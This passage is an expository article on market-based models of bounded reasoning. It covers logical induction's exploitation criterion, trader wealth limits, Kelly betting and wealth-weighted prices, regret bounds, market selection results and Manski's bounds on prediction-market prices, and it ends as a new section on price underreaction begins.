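# Trader budgets and wealth constraints in market-based models of bounded reasoning

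## What does it mean to treat a reasoner's beliefs as market prices?

Market-based models of bounded reasoning are mathematical theories of how a reasoner with limited time and computing power could assign probabilities. They represent the reasoner's beliefs as prices in an imaginary market, where simple strategies, called traders, buy and sell bets. The price of a bet is the reasoner's probability that the bet will pay. If the prices don't reflect a pattern, a trader that uses the pattern can profit until the prices change. How far a trader can move a price depends on how much it can afford to lose, so all of these models include limits on traders' wealth.

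*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the most ambitious theory of this kind, with a market that covers every sentence of a formal mathematical language. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in ordinary events such as elections, where each trader's wealth rises and falls with the quality of its forecasts.

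### Why ordinary probability theory gives no usable answer

Anyone can find out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 by computing long enough, without observing anything in the world. Someone who has not done the computation is still uncertain, and a probability of about one in ten seems sensible.

Standard probability theory forbids that answer. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic a true sentence follows from any premise, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, and the reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that it isn't, so the probability of a 7 has to be 0. The theory therefore permits only 0 or 1, and the reasoner cannot tell which without computing the digit.

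The statistician L. J. Savage complained that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the complaint in 1967 and judged the problem entirely general, since it concerns logical consequence itself and not just pi. One repair enforces the rule only for implications that somebody has already proved. The theory then no longer demands certainty before there is a proof, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't say what probability to assign until then.

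### Shares, prices and plausible worlds

In the market model, a share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner lists a price for every sentence, and a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. The reasoner also acts as a market maker, who must buy and sell shares in a sentence at the same listed price.

In logical induction, a deductive process determines which sentences are true. It is a slow procedure that outputs finitely many proven sentences each day and never takes one back. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Their standard formal example is a process whose output on day n is every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to get ahead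 of this process by assigning high prices to sentences that the process will eventually prove and low prices to those that it will refute.

Before a proof appears, a share has no agreed value, so the theory values it in many worlds at once. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that makes everything proven so far true and respects the meanings of "not", "and" and "or". Early on, the digit of pi is a 7 in some plausible worlds and a 3 in others. In some it is even both, because the process has not yet proved that a digit cannot have two values. Most of these worlds are mathematically impossible, but a reasoner with limited time cannot yet tell which.

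A trader is a strategy that takes the day's number and all prices up to and including that day's, and returns a list of shares to buy or sell. Its net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The table shows an example of one day's trading from Garrabrant and colleagues, with the cash flows added.

| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cash to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
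| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | −3.60 dollars |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | +0.15 dollars |
| Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) | 98 cents | sell 1 share | +0.98 dollars |

The trader has paid out a net 2.47 dollars, and its net worth depends on the world. Suppose these are its only trades and the process has proved nothing about any of the three sentences. In a plausible world where 1+1=2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares it bought are worthless and it owes 1 dollar on each of the four it sold, so its net worth is −6.47 dollars. No plausible world gives a lower figure, so this is its worst-case net worth. Once the process proves 1+1=2, worlds where that sentence is false are no longer plausible, and the trader's worst-case net worth rises to +0.53 dollars without any further trades.

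The one technical restriction on traders is that the number of shares they buy must vary continuously with the prices. Without it, a trader could exploit a sentence that amounts to "my price in this market is below 50 cents", which is true, and pays a dollar, exactly when its price is below 50 cents. The trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at or above it, leaving the reasoner with no safe price to list. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can list that price.

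### From the Dutch book to exploitation

The idea of testing beliefs by betting against them is much older. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, someone gives a sentence probability 0.51 and its denial probability 0.51. That person should be willing to pay 1.02 dollars for a bet on each, but exactly one of the bets will pay 1 dollar, so they lose 2 cents either way. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this form to defend the axioms of probability. Prices that break the axioms admit a Dutch book, and by a converse theorem from 1955, prices that obey them do not.

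The condition "whatever happens" causes trouble when the bets are on logical facts. Someone who prices the digit of pi at 10 cents is certain to lose to a bettor who has computed the digit and so knows which side to take. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in pointing out that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. To be safe from every such bookie, a reasoner would have to know all of logic.

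Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, traces the demand to the choice of worlds. In the argument, a set of bets is unacceptable if it loses in every world under consideration, and usually only logically possible worlds are considered. Pettigrew, developing Hacking's proposal, includes every world that the individual has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A student halfway through a truth table can then be unsure of the formula without being irrational, because the student has not yet ruled out every world where it is false. Plausible worlds play a similar role in logical induction, but they are more restricted. The rules for "not", "and" and "or" hold in them from the first day, so a formula that a truth table can verify is true in all of them, however long the table. The deductive process also eliminates worlds regardless of what the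 reasoner has worked out.

Besides changing the worlds, Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bettor. A trader counts only if a program can produce its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This admits many clever strategies but excludes those that would need an astronomical search. Finally, a reasoner fails their test only if it lets some trader's possible winnings grow without limit. The prices in the table above allow a Dutch book, since a share in 1+1=2 and a share in its denial together cost 95 cents and pay 1 dollar in every plausible world, but a reasoner can make that mistake on a given day and still pass.

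The exact definition is as follows. Let $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{V}})$ be the trade that a trader makes on day $i$ when it faces the price sequence $\overline{\mathbb{V}}$, cash included. Let $D_n$ be the set of sentences proven by day $n$, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ the set of plausible worlds on that day. The trader exploits the prices, relative to the deductive process, if the set of values

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{V}})\Big) \;:\; n \in \mathbb{N}^+,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

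has a lower bound but no upper bound. Each value in the set is the trader's net worth after some day, as computed in some world that was plausible on that day. So there has to be a floor that the trader's net worth never breaks, on any day, in any plausible world, while no ceiling holds.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the definition of exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof appears on day 100. Until then, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false and the shares are worthless, so the trader's worst-case net worth falls by 50 cents a day and reaches −$49.50 after day 99. On day 100, the proof rules out those worlds. The trader now holds 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100 in every remaining world, so it is $50 ahead. It then gains 50 cents a day forever by paying 50 cents for a share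 worth a dollar. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$49.50 and has no upper limit.

The definition allows a trader's worst-case loss to be any finite amount. If the proof had taken a billion days, the trader would still have exploited the market, even though its worst-case loss would have reached almost half a billion dollars.

The definition also allows a trader to exploit a market without ever holding a share that is known to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences that can't be proved individually, although it can be proved that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents each and ten of the second at 30 cents each, spending 5 dollars in all. Once the process proves "one or the other", at least ten of the shares are worth a dollar each in every plausible world. The trader is then permanently ahead by at least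 5 dollars, though nobody will ever learn which ten shares are good. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

A trader can exploit the market even if its gains appear in only some of the plausible worlds. Suppose the process will never prove or refute a certain sentence, and the sentence's price falls to 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, halving each time. A trader that buys one share at each price spends less than a dollar in total. It loses that money in worlds where the sentence is false, but its net worth grows without limit in worlds where the sentence is true. The definition of exploitation counts these gains, though one can reasonably question whether a reasoner should care about riches in a world that may not be the actual one.

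A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices relative to that process. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by giving an algorithm that produces one.

Philosophers object to betting arguments on the grounds that a person with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookie and can always refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on the subject sets out this objection at length. It has less force here because the model requires the reasoner to trade, and the criterion covers every efficient trader, including the clever ones. One can still dispute whether resistance to such traders is a good measure of reasoning. The case for it rests mostly on how many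 other desirable properties, such as calibration, Garrabrant and colleagues derive from the criterion.

### Kinds of wealth limit

Wealth first enters the theory through the floor on losses, and the definition would be useless without it. Suppose a market prices "the nth digit of pi is odd" at 50 cents for each large n, which seems exactly right. A trader stakes 1 dollar on odd and doubles its stake on the next digit after each loss. Its first win recovers all its losses and leaves it 1 dollar up, and it then starts again. This strategy requires no knowledge of pi, yet its winnings grow forever. But ten losses in a row cost 1,023 dollars, and if the digits behave like coin tosses, ever longer losing runs will occur. The trader's possible debt therefore has no limit, so a floor on losses rules the strategy out. *Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (2026) gives a similar rule from mathematical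 finance, which calls a strategy admissible only if its wealth has a lower bound, in order to exclude doubling.

A floor of this sort, fixed in advance, is a trader's budget, the most it may lose in any plausible world. The definition of exploitation lets each trader have its own budget of any finite size. A budget limits purchases only when they could lose money. If 1+1=2 trades at 90 cents and its denial at 5 cents, a trader with a one-cent budget may buy a million shares of each, because it spends 950,000 dollars on holdings worth a million dollars in every plausible world. But if a trader with a 10-dollar budget buys only shares of 1+1=2, at 50 cents each and before the statement is proved, it can buy 20 and must then wait for the proof before buying more.

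Wealth can also be a starting stake that grows or shrinks with results. In the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues study, traders begin with shares of a fixed total and bet against one another through an auctioneer who neither gains nor loses, so one trader's profit is another's loss. Each trader is a Kelly bettor, meaning it bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. Suppose a trader owns 10 percent of the money and gives an event probability 0.8 when the price is 50 cents. The trader ends up with 16 percent of the money if the event happens and 4 percent if it doesn't. Unlike a budget, which only limits how much a trader can lose, current wealth in this market also determines how much the trader's opinion counts in the next price.

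A cap on the size of each trade stops the doubling strategy, which needs ever larger stakes, but it does not limit total losses. The trader in the "1+1=2" example never buys more than one share a day, and its worst-case loss still grows for as long as the proof is delayed. Such a cap also could not replace the floor on losses in the definition of exploitation. If a trader buys one share of "the nth digit is odd" each day at 50 cents, its running total behaves like the score in an endless coin-tossing game, which eventually rises above and falls below every level. Without the floor, that trader would count as exploiting a market whose prices were right all along.

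## How does a trader's wealth become influence over the price?

In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth. This follows from how much a Kelly bettor stakes, so we first work out a single bet.

### The Kelly bet

Suppose a trader with wealth $w$ gives a sentence probability $p$, and a share in it costs $m$ dollars. If $p$ is above $m$, the trader expects a profit on every share and maximises its expected profit by staking all its wealth. A trader that does this every round goes bankrupt at its first mistake. Staking a small fixed sum avoids that, but then the stakes don't grow with the winnings.

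A Kelly bettor avoids both problems by maximising expected log wealth, a rule John Kelly published in 1956. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor that is unsure of the outcome never stakes everything. The rule also gives the fastest long-run growth if the trader's probabilities are right, because each round multiplies wealth by some factor and logarithms turn products into sums.

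If the trader buys $q$ shares, it ends up with $w+(1-m)q$ if the sentence is true and $w-mq$ if it is false. It therefore chooses $q$ to maximise

$$p\ln\big(w+(1-m)q\big)+(1-p)\ln\big(w-mq\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero and solving gives

$$q = w\,\frac{p-m}{m(1-m)}.$$

These shares cost $mq$, a fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of the trader's wealth. At a price of 60 cents, a trader with belief 0.8 spends half its wealth. If $p$ is below $m$, then $q$ is negative and the trader sells. A seller risks $1-m$ dollars on each share, so it risks a fraction $(m-p)/m$ of its wealth. At 60 cents, a trader with belief 0.4 risks a third of its wealth.

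### The clearing price

The auctioneer needs a price at which purchases and sales balance, so that the $q$'s of all traders add up to zero. Traders take the price as given and ignore their own effect on it. If trader $i$ has belief $p_i$ and owns a share $w_i$ of all the money, the condition is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{p_i-m}{m(1-m)}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

Beygelzimer and colleagues present this as a simpler way to obtain a price formula that the economist Mark Rubinstein derived in the 1970s. The result depends on traders scaling their bets to their wealth, as in Kelly betting. Traders who spend a fixed budget instead can keep the price away from the average belief.

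For example, an optimist with belief 0.8 and a sceptic with belief 0.4 might each have 50 dollars. At a price of 60 cents, the optimist spends 25 dollars on 41⅔ shares, and the sceptic sells the same number, risking 40 cents on each.

### Wealth shares behave like credences

Putting the Kelly bet back into the trader's final wealth gives

$$w\cdot\frac{p}{m}\ \text{ if the sentence is true,}\qquad w\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-m}\ \text{ if it is false.}$$

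After each outcome, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability the trader gave that outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. If the sentence in the example turns out true, the optimist has 66.67 dollars and the sceptic 33.33, so their shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the price of the next contract is about 67 cents. If it turns out false, the optimist has 25 dollars and the sceptic 75, and the next price is 50 cents. In both cases the price moves towards the evidence because wealth has shifted between the traders, even though neither has changed its beliefs.

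Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. A person who is unsure which of several forecasters is right, and has credence $w_i$ in forecaster $i$, predicts $\sum_i w_i p_i$, the same as the market price. After a "yes", Bayes' rule changes the credence in forecaster $i$ to $w_i p_i/\sum_j w_j p_j$, the same as trader $i$'s new share of the money. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive the equivalence in a model where traders also consume part of their wealth, and conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

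The initial distribution of money is then the market's prior. A trader that starts with a millionth of the money is equivalent to a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million. Starting weights play a similar role in the logical induction algorithm. The market also shares a serious weakness of Bayes' rule, because a trader that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses all its money and never gets any back.

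Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The traders bet on 150 independent events, each with a true probability of 0.5, and the price closely followed the proportion of events that had occurred so far. After 15 events, 10 of which had occurred, traders with beliefs near two thirds were the richest. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the posterior for 10 successes in 15 trials, starting from a uniform prior.

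### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

Bayes' rule is the right way to learn if one of the traders is right about how the world works. The market also has a guarantee that holds without this assumption. The guarantee is stated in terms of log loss, which is $\ln(1/x)$ in each round, where $x$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not.

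Let $L$ be the total log loss of the price over some number of rounds, and $L_i$ that of trader $i$. Since each outcome multiplies the trader's wealth by its probability over the market's, the trader ends up with a share $w_i e^{L-L_i}$ of the money, where $w_i$ is its starting share. No trader can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$L \le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

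If the best trader started with half the money, the regret of the price is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it started with 1/1024 of the money, the bound is $\ln 1024$, about 6.93. These bounds are totals for the whole run, however long it lasts. A forecaster that always predicts 50 percent loses 0.69 in every round, so the market's regret with 1,024 equally rich traders is at most what that forecaster loses in ten rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is less than 0.0007 per round. Doubling the number of equally rich traders adds only another 0.69 to the bound, so a market can include a great many bad traders with little extra regret. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

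The bound does not limit when the losses occur, so the market may incur most of them in the first few rounds or in the few that matter most. The proof of the bound also requires every bet to settle before the next one opens, because it counts only money that traders have already won or lost. Bets on mathematical sentences do not meet this condition, because a sentence may be proved only after later bets have opened.

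### Betting less than the Kelly amount

Full Kelly bets make wealth swing sharply, so many gamblers who use the rule stake only a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of what it prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with belief $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)m$, a weighted average of its own belief $p$ and the price $m$. With $\lambda=0.2$ and a price of 60 cents, the optimist from the earlier example bets as though its belief were 0.64.

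The fraction therefore measures the trader's confidence. A trader that has seen 20 relevant trials and thinks the rest of the market has seen 80 should use a fraction of 0.2. Among perfectly rational opponents, it should use zero, because the price would already reflect everything it knows. Real forecasters also have reason to be modest, because in an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the unweighted average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

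With fractional bets the clearing price becomes

$$m=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i w_i},$$

so a trader with 50 dollars that bets a fifth of the Kelly amount has the same pull on the price as a full Kelly bettor with 10 dollars.

Cautious betting also slows the market down. A trader that bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount multiplies its wealth after a "yes" by $1-\lambda+\lambda p/m$, which is at least $(p/m)^\lambda$, and an analogous inequality holds after a "no". Repeating the regret argument with this factor gives a bound of $\ln(1/w)/\lambda$. For a trader with half the money, the bound rises from 0.69 at $\lambda=1$ to about 3.5 at $\lambda=0.2$ and 69 at $\lambda=0.01$.

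In Beygelzimer and colleagues' simulation of fractional betting, 100 traders with $\lambda=0.2$ again bet on 150 events with a true probability of 0.5. This time the price kept fluctuating while the observed frequency of "yes" converged towards one half, and money stayed spread over a wider range of beliefs than it would under Bayes' rule. The price closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each outcome counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it. An outcome 17 rounds back therefore has about half the weight of the latest. The researchers chose 0.96 by hand to fit the run and have no theorem that predicts it.

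### Does wealth go to the accurate traders?

The regret bound compares the price with the best trader in the market, who may still forecast poorly. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) studies traders with fixed beliefs who bet on independent events that all have the same true probability. It proves that if every trader is a full Kelly bettor, the one with the lowest expected log loss ends up with all the money, and the price converges to that trader's belief. With beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 and a true probability of 0.6, the price goes to 0.8 and stays there. From then on, the market's expected log loss is about 0.105 higher per round than that of a forecaster who says 0.6. This doesn't violate the regret bound, because no trader in the market believes 0.6.

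"Accurate" here means accurate by log loss, and other measures can disagree. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, and a forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster is slightly better than the prices by squared error, but a Kelly bettor using the forecaster's probabilities loses 28 cents per dollar on average. The prices are clearly better by log loss, so the theory predicts the Kelly bettor's losses. Gu and colleagues also prove that each proper scoring rule (a measure under which honest forecasts score best) has its own matching betting strategy. In a market liquid enough to absorb the bets, that strategy makes a profit on average whenever the forecaster beats the price on that measure. For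 squared error, the strategy is to buy shares in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price.

A trader can make an expected profit on every bet and still go broke. In another example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 0.6 and the forecaster says 0.9. The forecast is less accurate than the price, but buying a share earns 10 cents on average. A full Kelly bettor who believes the forecast stakes 80 percent of its wealth each time. If the price stays at 50 cents, its expected wealth grows by 16 percent a round, but after ten rounds with six wins, the typical number, it has about 5 percent of its starting wealth. The growth in expected wealth comes from a few extremely lucky runs. Blume and Easley also argue that expected returns do not determine which traders survive. They make this argument against economic models in which traders with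 wrong beliefs earn higher expected returns by taking more risk.

Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and so pull prices towards the true value. A 1992 model by Blume and Easley only partly supports this. When all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise expected log wealth end up with all the wealth, but if no trader does this, an inaccurate forecaster can win. In the model in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), traders choose how much to save and all discount the future at the same rate, and inaccurate forecasters lose their wealth.

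Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that the result depends on complete markets, meaning markets in which traders can bet on every possible outcome separately. If markets are complete and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, then only patience and beliefs determine who survives, and attitudes to risk make no difference. Their 2008 survey expresses this as a survival index for events with fixed probabilities,

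$$\ln\beta_i - I(p_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor and $I(p_i)$ is the expected extra log loss per round from using the trader's belief in place of the true probability. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market loses its wealth in the long run. Patience can therefore make up for error. If the true probability is 0.6, a trader who says 0.8 and reinvests 99 percent of its wealth each round outlasts one who says exactly 0.6 and reinvests 88 percent.

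In incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose even if they are as patient as everyone else. In Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, and accurate traders sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less. Their savings dwindle, and eventually the optimists own everything. If the market offered the right additional contract, the accurate traders could bet against the optimists directly. Market frictions can also protect poor reasoners. In the evolutionary model of *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), their survival depends on differences in frictions and on how the types of trader affect one another.

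Some of these obstacles disappear in an imaginary market inside a reasoner. Its traders consume nothing, and its designer can require them all to bet by the Kelly rule. But the designer still has to supply the traders, and if their beliefs are fixed, a market of full Kelly bettors can't end up more accurate than its best trader.

### Why a market may need its inaccurate traders

Smaller bets can remove that ceiling. Kets and colleagues reran their market with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, but had both traders bet only 1 percent of the Kelly amount. They averaged the last 10,000 rounds of 1,000 simulations, each 100,000 rounds long. Both traders survived, and the average price matched the true probability of 0.6, which neither believed. The less accurate trader, at 0.3, kept about 40 percent of the money. The pattern was the same for traders who bet less than Kelly bettors because they were more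 risk-averse.

The equivalence between fractional bets and compromise beliefs explains why. Suppose the trader at 0.8 owns nearly everything, so the price is close to 80 cents. If the trader at 0.3 bets 1 percent of the Kelly amount, it acts on a belief of 0.795, which is closer to 0.6 than 0.8 is, so it gains. If the trader at 0.3 owned nearly everything instead, the trader at 0.8 would act on a belief of 0.305 and also gain, so neither can wipe the other out. A full Kelly bettor acts on its own belief whatever the price, so the trader at 0.3 would keep losing to the trader at 0.8 even when the price is far too high. By this argument, the trader at 0.3 can recover as long as both bet less than about 85 percent of the Kelly amount, which fits the wide range of fractions at which Kets and colleagues saw both survive.

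They conjecture, but could not prove, that the average price approaches the truth as bets shrink. They do prove that this does not happen if the true probability lies outside the range of the two traders' beliefs. The trader nearer the truth then ends up with all the wealth, under any betting rule that meets a few mild conditions: a trader never bets more than it has, stops betting only when the price equals its belief, bets no less when the price is further from its belief, and never stakes all its wealth unless the bet is free. The economists' results differ because the traders in Sandroni's model and in Blume and Easley's make optimal plans over an infinite future, whereas these traders choose one bet at a time.

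*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the economists' models to traders who learn from prices, but not fully rationally. It argues that a market that keeps only its most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could gain from opposite biases cancelling out.

The improvement comes slowly. When the optimist and the sceptic have 50 dollars each, one "yes" outcome moves the next price from 60 cents to 67 under full Kelly betting. If both bet 1 percent of the Kelly amount, the price moves to 60.07 cents. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) reports a similar effect in a different kind of market, where traders with limited budgets take turns trading with an automated market maker. In its experiments, prices reached the traders' belief whatever the budget, at a speed proportional to the budget.

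### Traders that learn

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study competition between traders whose beliefs change with experience. In each round, one of several outcomes occurs, with fixed probabilities, and each trader divides its whole wealth among contracts on the outcomes. Dividing it in proportion to one's beliefs is a form of Kelly betting. Easley and colleagues measure each trader's regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight. The logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth then equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth, so a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

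Good learning algorithms that assume nothing about the world guarantee that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks to zero. Such a learner's share of the money still goes to zero when it trades against a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of candidate probabilities, one of which is correct, because the Bayesian's expected regret never exceeds a constant.

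A trader can lose most of its relative wealth and still be an excellent forecaster. On a yes/no contract, a Bayesian whose prior covers every probability between 0 and 1 accumulates regret of about half the logarithm of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, its wealth relative to a trader who knew the true probability from the start has fallen to roughly a thousandth. By then its forecasts are typically off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the price would be nearly the same whichever trader held the wealth.

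The Bayesian's win, however, depends on having the true probability on its list and updating accurately. If the true probability is missing, the Bayesian settles on the nearest candidate, its regret grows in proportion to time, and it eventually loses everything to any learner whose regret per round goes to zero. If its best candidate is off by $\epsilon$, Easley and colleagues estimate that it keeps more than half the money for at most about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds against a rival with constant regret, and about $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds against one whose regret grows like the square root of time. For an error of one percentage point, those are 10,000 and 100 million rounds, up to constant factors. Small random mistakes in updating also make the Bayesian lose everything, even if they average out to zero, because they keep it from settling on one candidate. To guard against a bad list, Easley and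 colleagues propose running a more cautious learner alongside the Bayesian and switching to it permanently once the Bayesian has fallen far enough behind.

They also show that a Bayesian adapts slowly when the world changes, and so does a market of full Kelly bettors, because its wealth shares follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 for 100 rounds and then drops to 0.4. By round 100, the optimist with belief 0.8 is typically more than 300 trillion times as rich as the sceptic with belief 0.4. The sceptic's belief is now correct, but it needs about 88 rounds to match the optimist's wealth, and the price stays near 80 cents for most of that time. If the change came after 10,000 rounds instead, the sceptic would need almost 8,800. The regret bound still holds, since it compares the price only with the best single trader over the whole run.

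Easley and colleagues' remedy is to add a small amount, $1/t^2$ in round $t$, to every hypothesis's weight after each update, then rescale the weights to sum to one. Regret stays constant if the world does not change, and grows only logarithmically with time if it changes a few times. In a market, where wealth shares serve as the weights, the remedy would pay every trader a small allowance each round. The sceptic would then still own at least about a ten-thousandth of the money at round 100, and would catch up in about 24 rounds.

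## When do limited budgets keep prices away from what traders know?

Kelly bettors stake more the further their beliefs are from the price, which makes the price a wealth-weighted average of those beliefs. This no longer holds when traders put a fixed budget on whichever side looks better, because a trader whose probability is slightly above the price spends as much as one who is certain.

### Manski's bounds

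Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, works out the price in a market of such traders. Suppose they all have the same budget and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. If a share costs $p$ dollars, a trader with a belief above $p$ expects to gain on every share, so it spends its whole budget on them, while a trader with a belief below $p$ spends everything on shares in the denial, which cost $1-p$.

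Let $F$ be the fraction of traders with beliefs above $p$. Per dollar of budget, they buy $F/p$ shares in the sentence, and the others buy $(1-F)/(1-p)$ shares in its denial. Each share in the sentence needs a matching share in the denial, because the two together cost 1 dollar and pay 1 dollar. So

$$\frac{F}{p}=\frac{1-F}{1-p},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad F=p.$$

The price equals the fraction of traders who assign the sentence a probability above the price. At 60 cents, 60 percent of traders have beliefs above 0.6, but the price doesn't depend on how far above. If they are all barely above 0.6 and the other 40 percent are at 0, the mean belief is about 0.36. If they are all certain the sentence is true and the rest are barely below 0.6, the mean is about 0.84. In general, the mean belief can lie anywhere between $p^2$ and $2p-p^2$. This range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from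 0.25 to 0.75. At 95 cents, it runs from 0.90 to just under 1.

If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the same formula applies to shares of money instead of shares of traders. At a price of 60 cents, traders with beliefs above 0.6 have 60 percent of the money.

Learning from the price may not help either. A trader with a belief of 0.9 who sees a price of 60 cents and moves halfway towards it ends up at 0.75. That is still above the price, so the trader spends its whole budget as before. Manski shows that the price stays the same as long as no trader's belief crosses it.

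The economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) responded to an early version of Manski's argument. It objected that nobody has to claim the price is a mean belief, since the usual claim is that prices predict events well. It added that Manski offers no better way to combine what traders know. That is fair, but fixed budgets can also make the forecast worse. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 and their mean, 0.7, is the correct probability. Manski's condition then gives a price of 64 cents, which is too low. The economist Mukhtar Ali derived the same condition for two-horse races in 1977 and offered it as an explanation of the favourite-longshot bias, in which favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often.

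### How large is the gap in practice?

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that Manski chose the worst case. Risk-averse traders stake only part of their money when the price is close to their belief. Kelly bettors are one example, and in a market of Kelly bettors the price equals the mean belief if wealth and beliefs are unrelated. Gjerstad (2004) independently made a similar reply in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*.

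For other attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz computed the price numerically. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the mean. Even Manski's condition gives a price fairly close to the mean in this case. With beliefs between 0.65 and 0.75, the price is 68 cents and the mean is 70. Traders bolder than Kelly bettors move the price towards 50 cents, while more cautious traders move it towards 0 or 1 dollar, because they stake much only when they disagree strongly with the price, which gives extreme opinions more weight.

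On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62 percent of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz asked which distributions of belief would fit both numbers. The mean belief was 0.55 if traders were Kelly bettors, and between 0.57 and 0.59 if they had fixed budgets, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution.

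Their larger data set came from a free contest in which about 1,320 people per game estimated American football teams' chances of winning. Prices in a real-money market were close to the contestants' average forecast. Where the two differed, prices were further from 50 cents, whereas fixed budgets would have moved them closer to it. This evidence is limited because the contestants may not have resembled the traders. The researchers also dropped the roughly 40 percent of contestants who often answered 0 or 1, but report that this made little difference to the results.

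For people with moderately different opinions, the gap is probably a few points at most. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that it may be larger when beliefs are very dispersed or fall into two opposed camps. That could happen in an imaginary market inside a reasoner, whose traders may include one rule that always buys and another that always sells. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts their result for Kelly bettors and concludes that a price depends jointly on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk.

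### Why prices underreact to news

Limited budgets can also distort how a price responds to evidence, even when every trader interprets the evidence correctly. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) explains this with a football match between Italy and Denmark.

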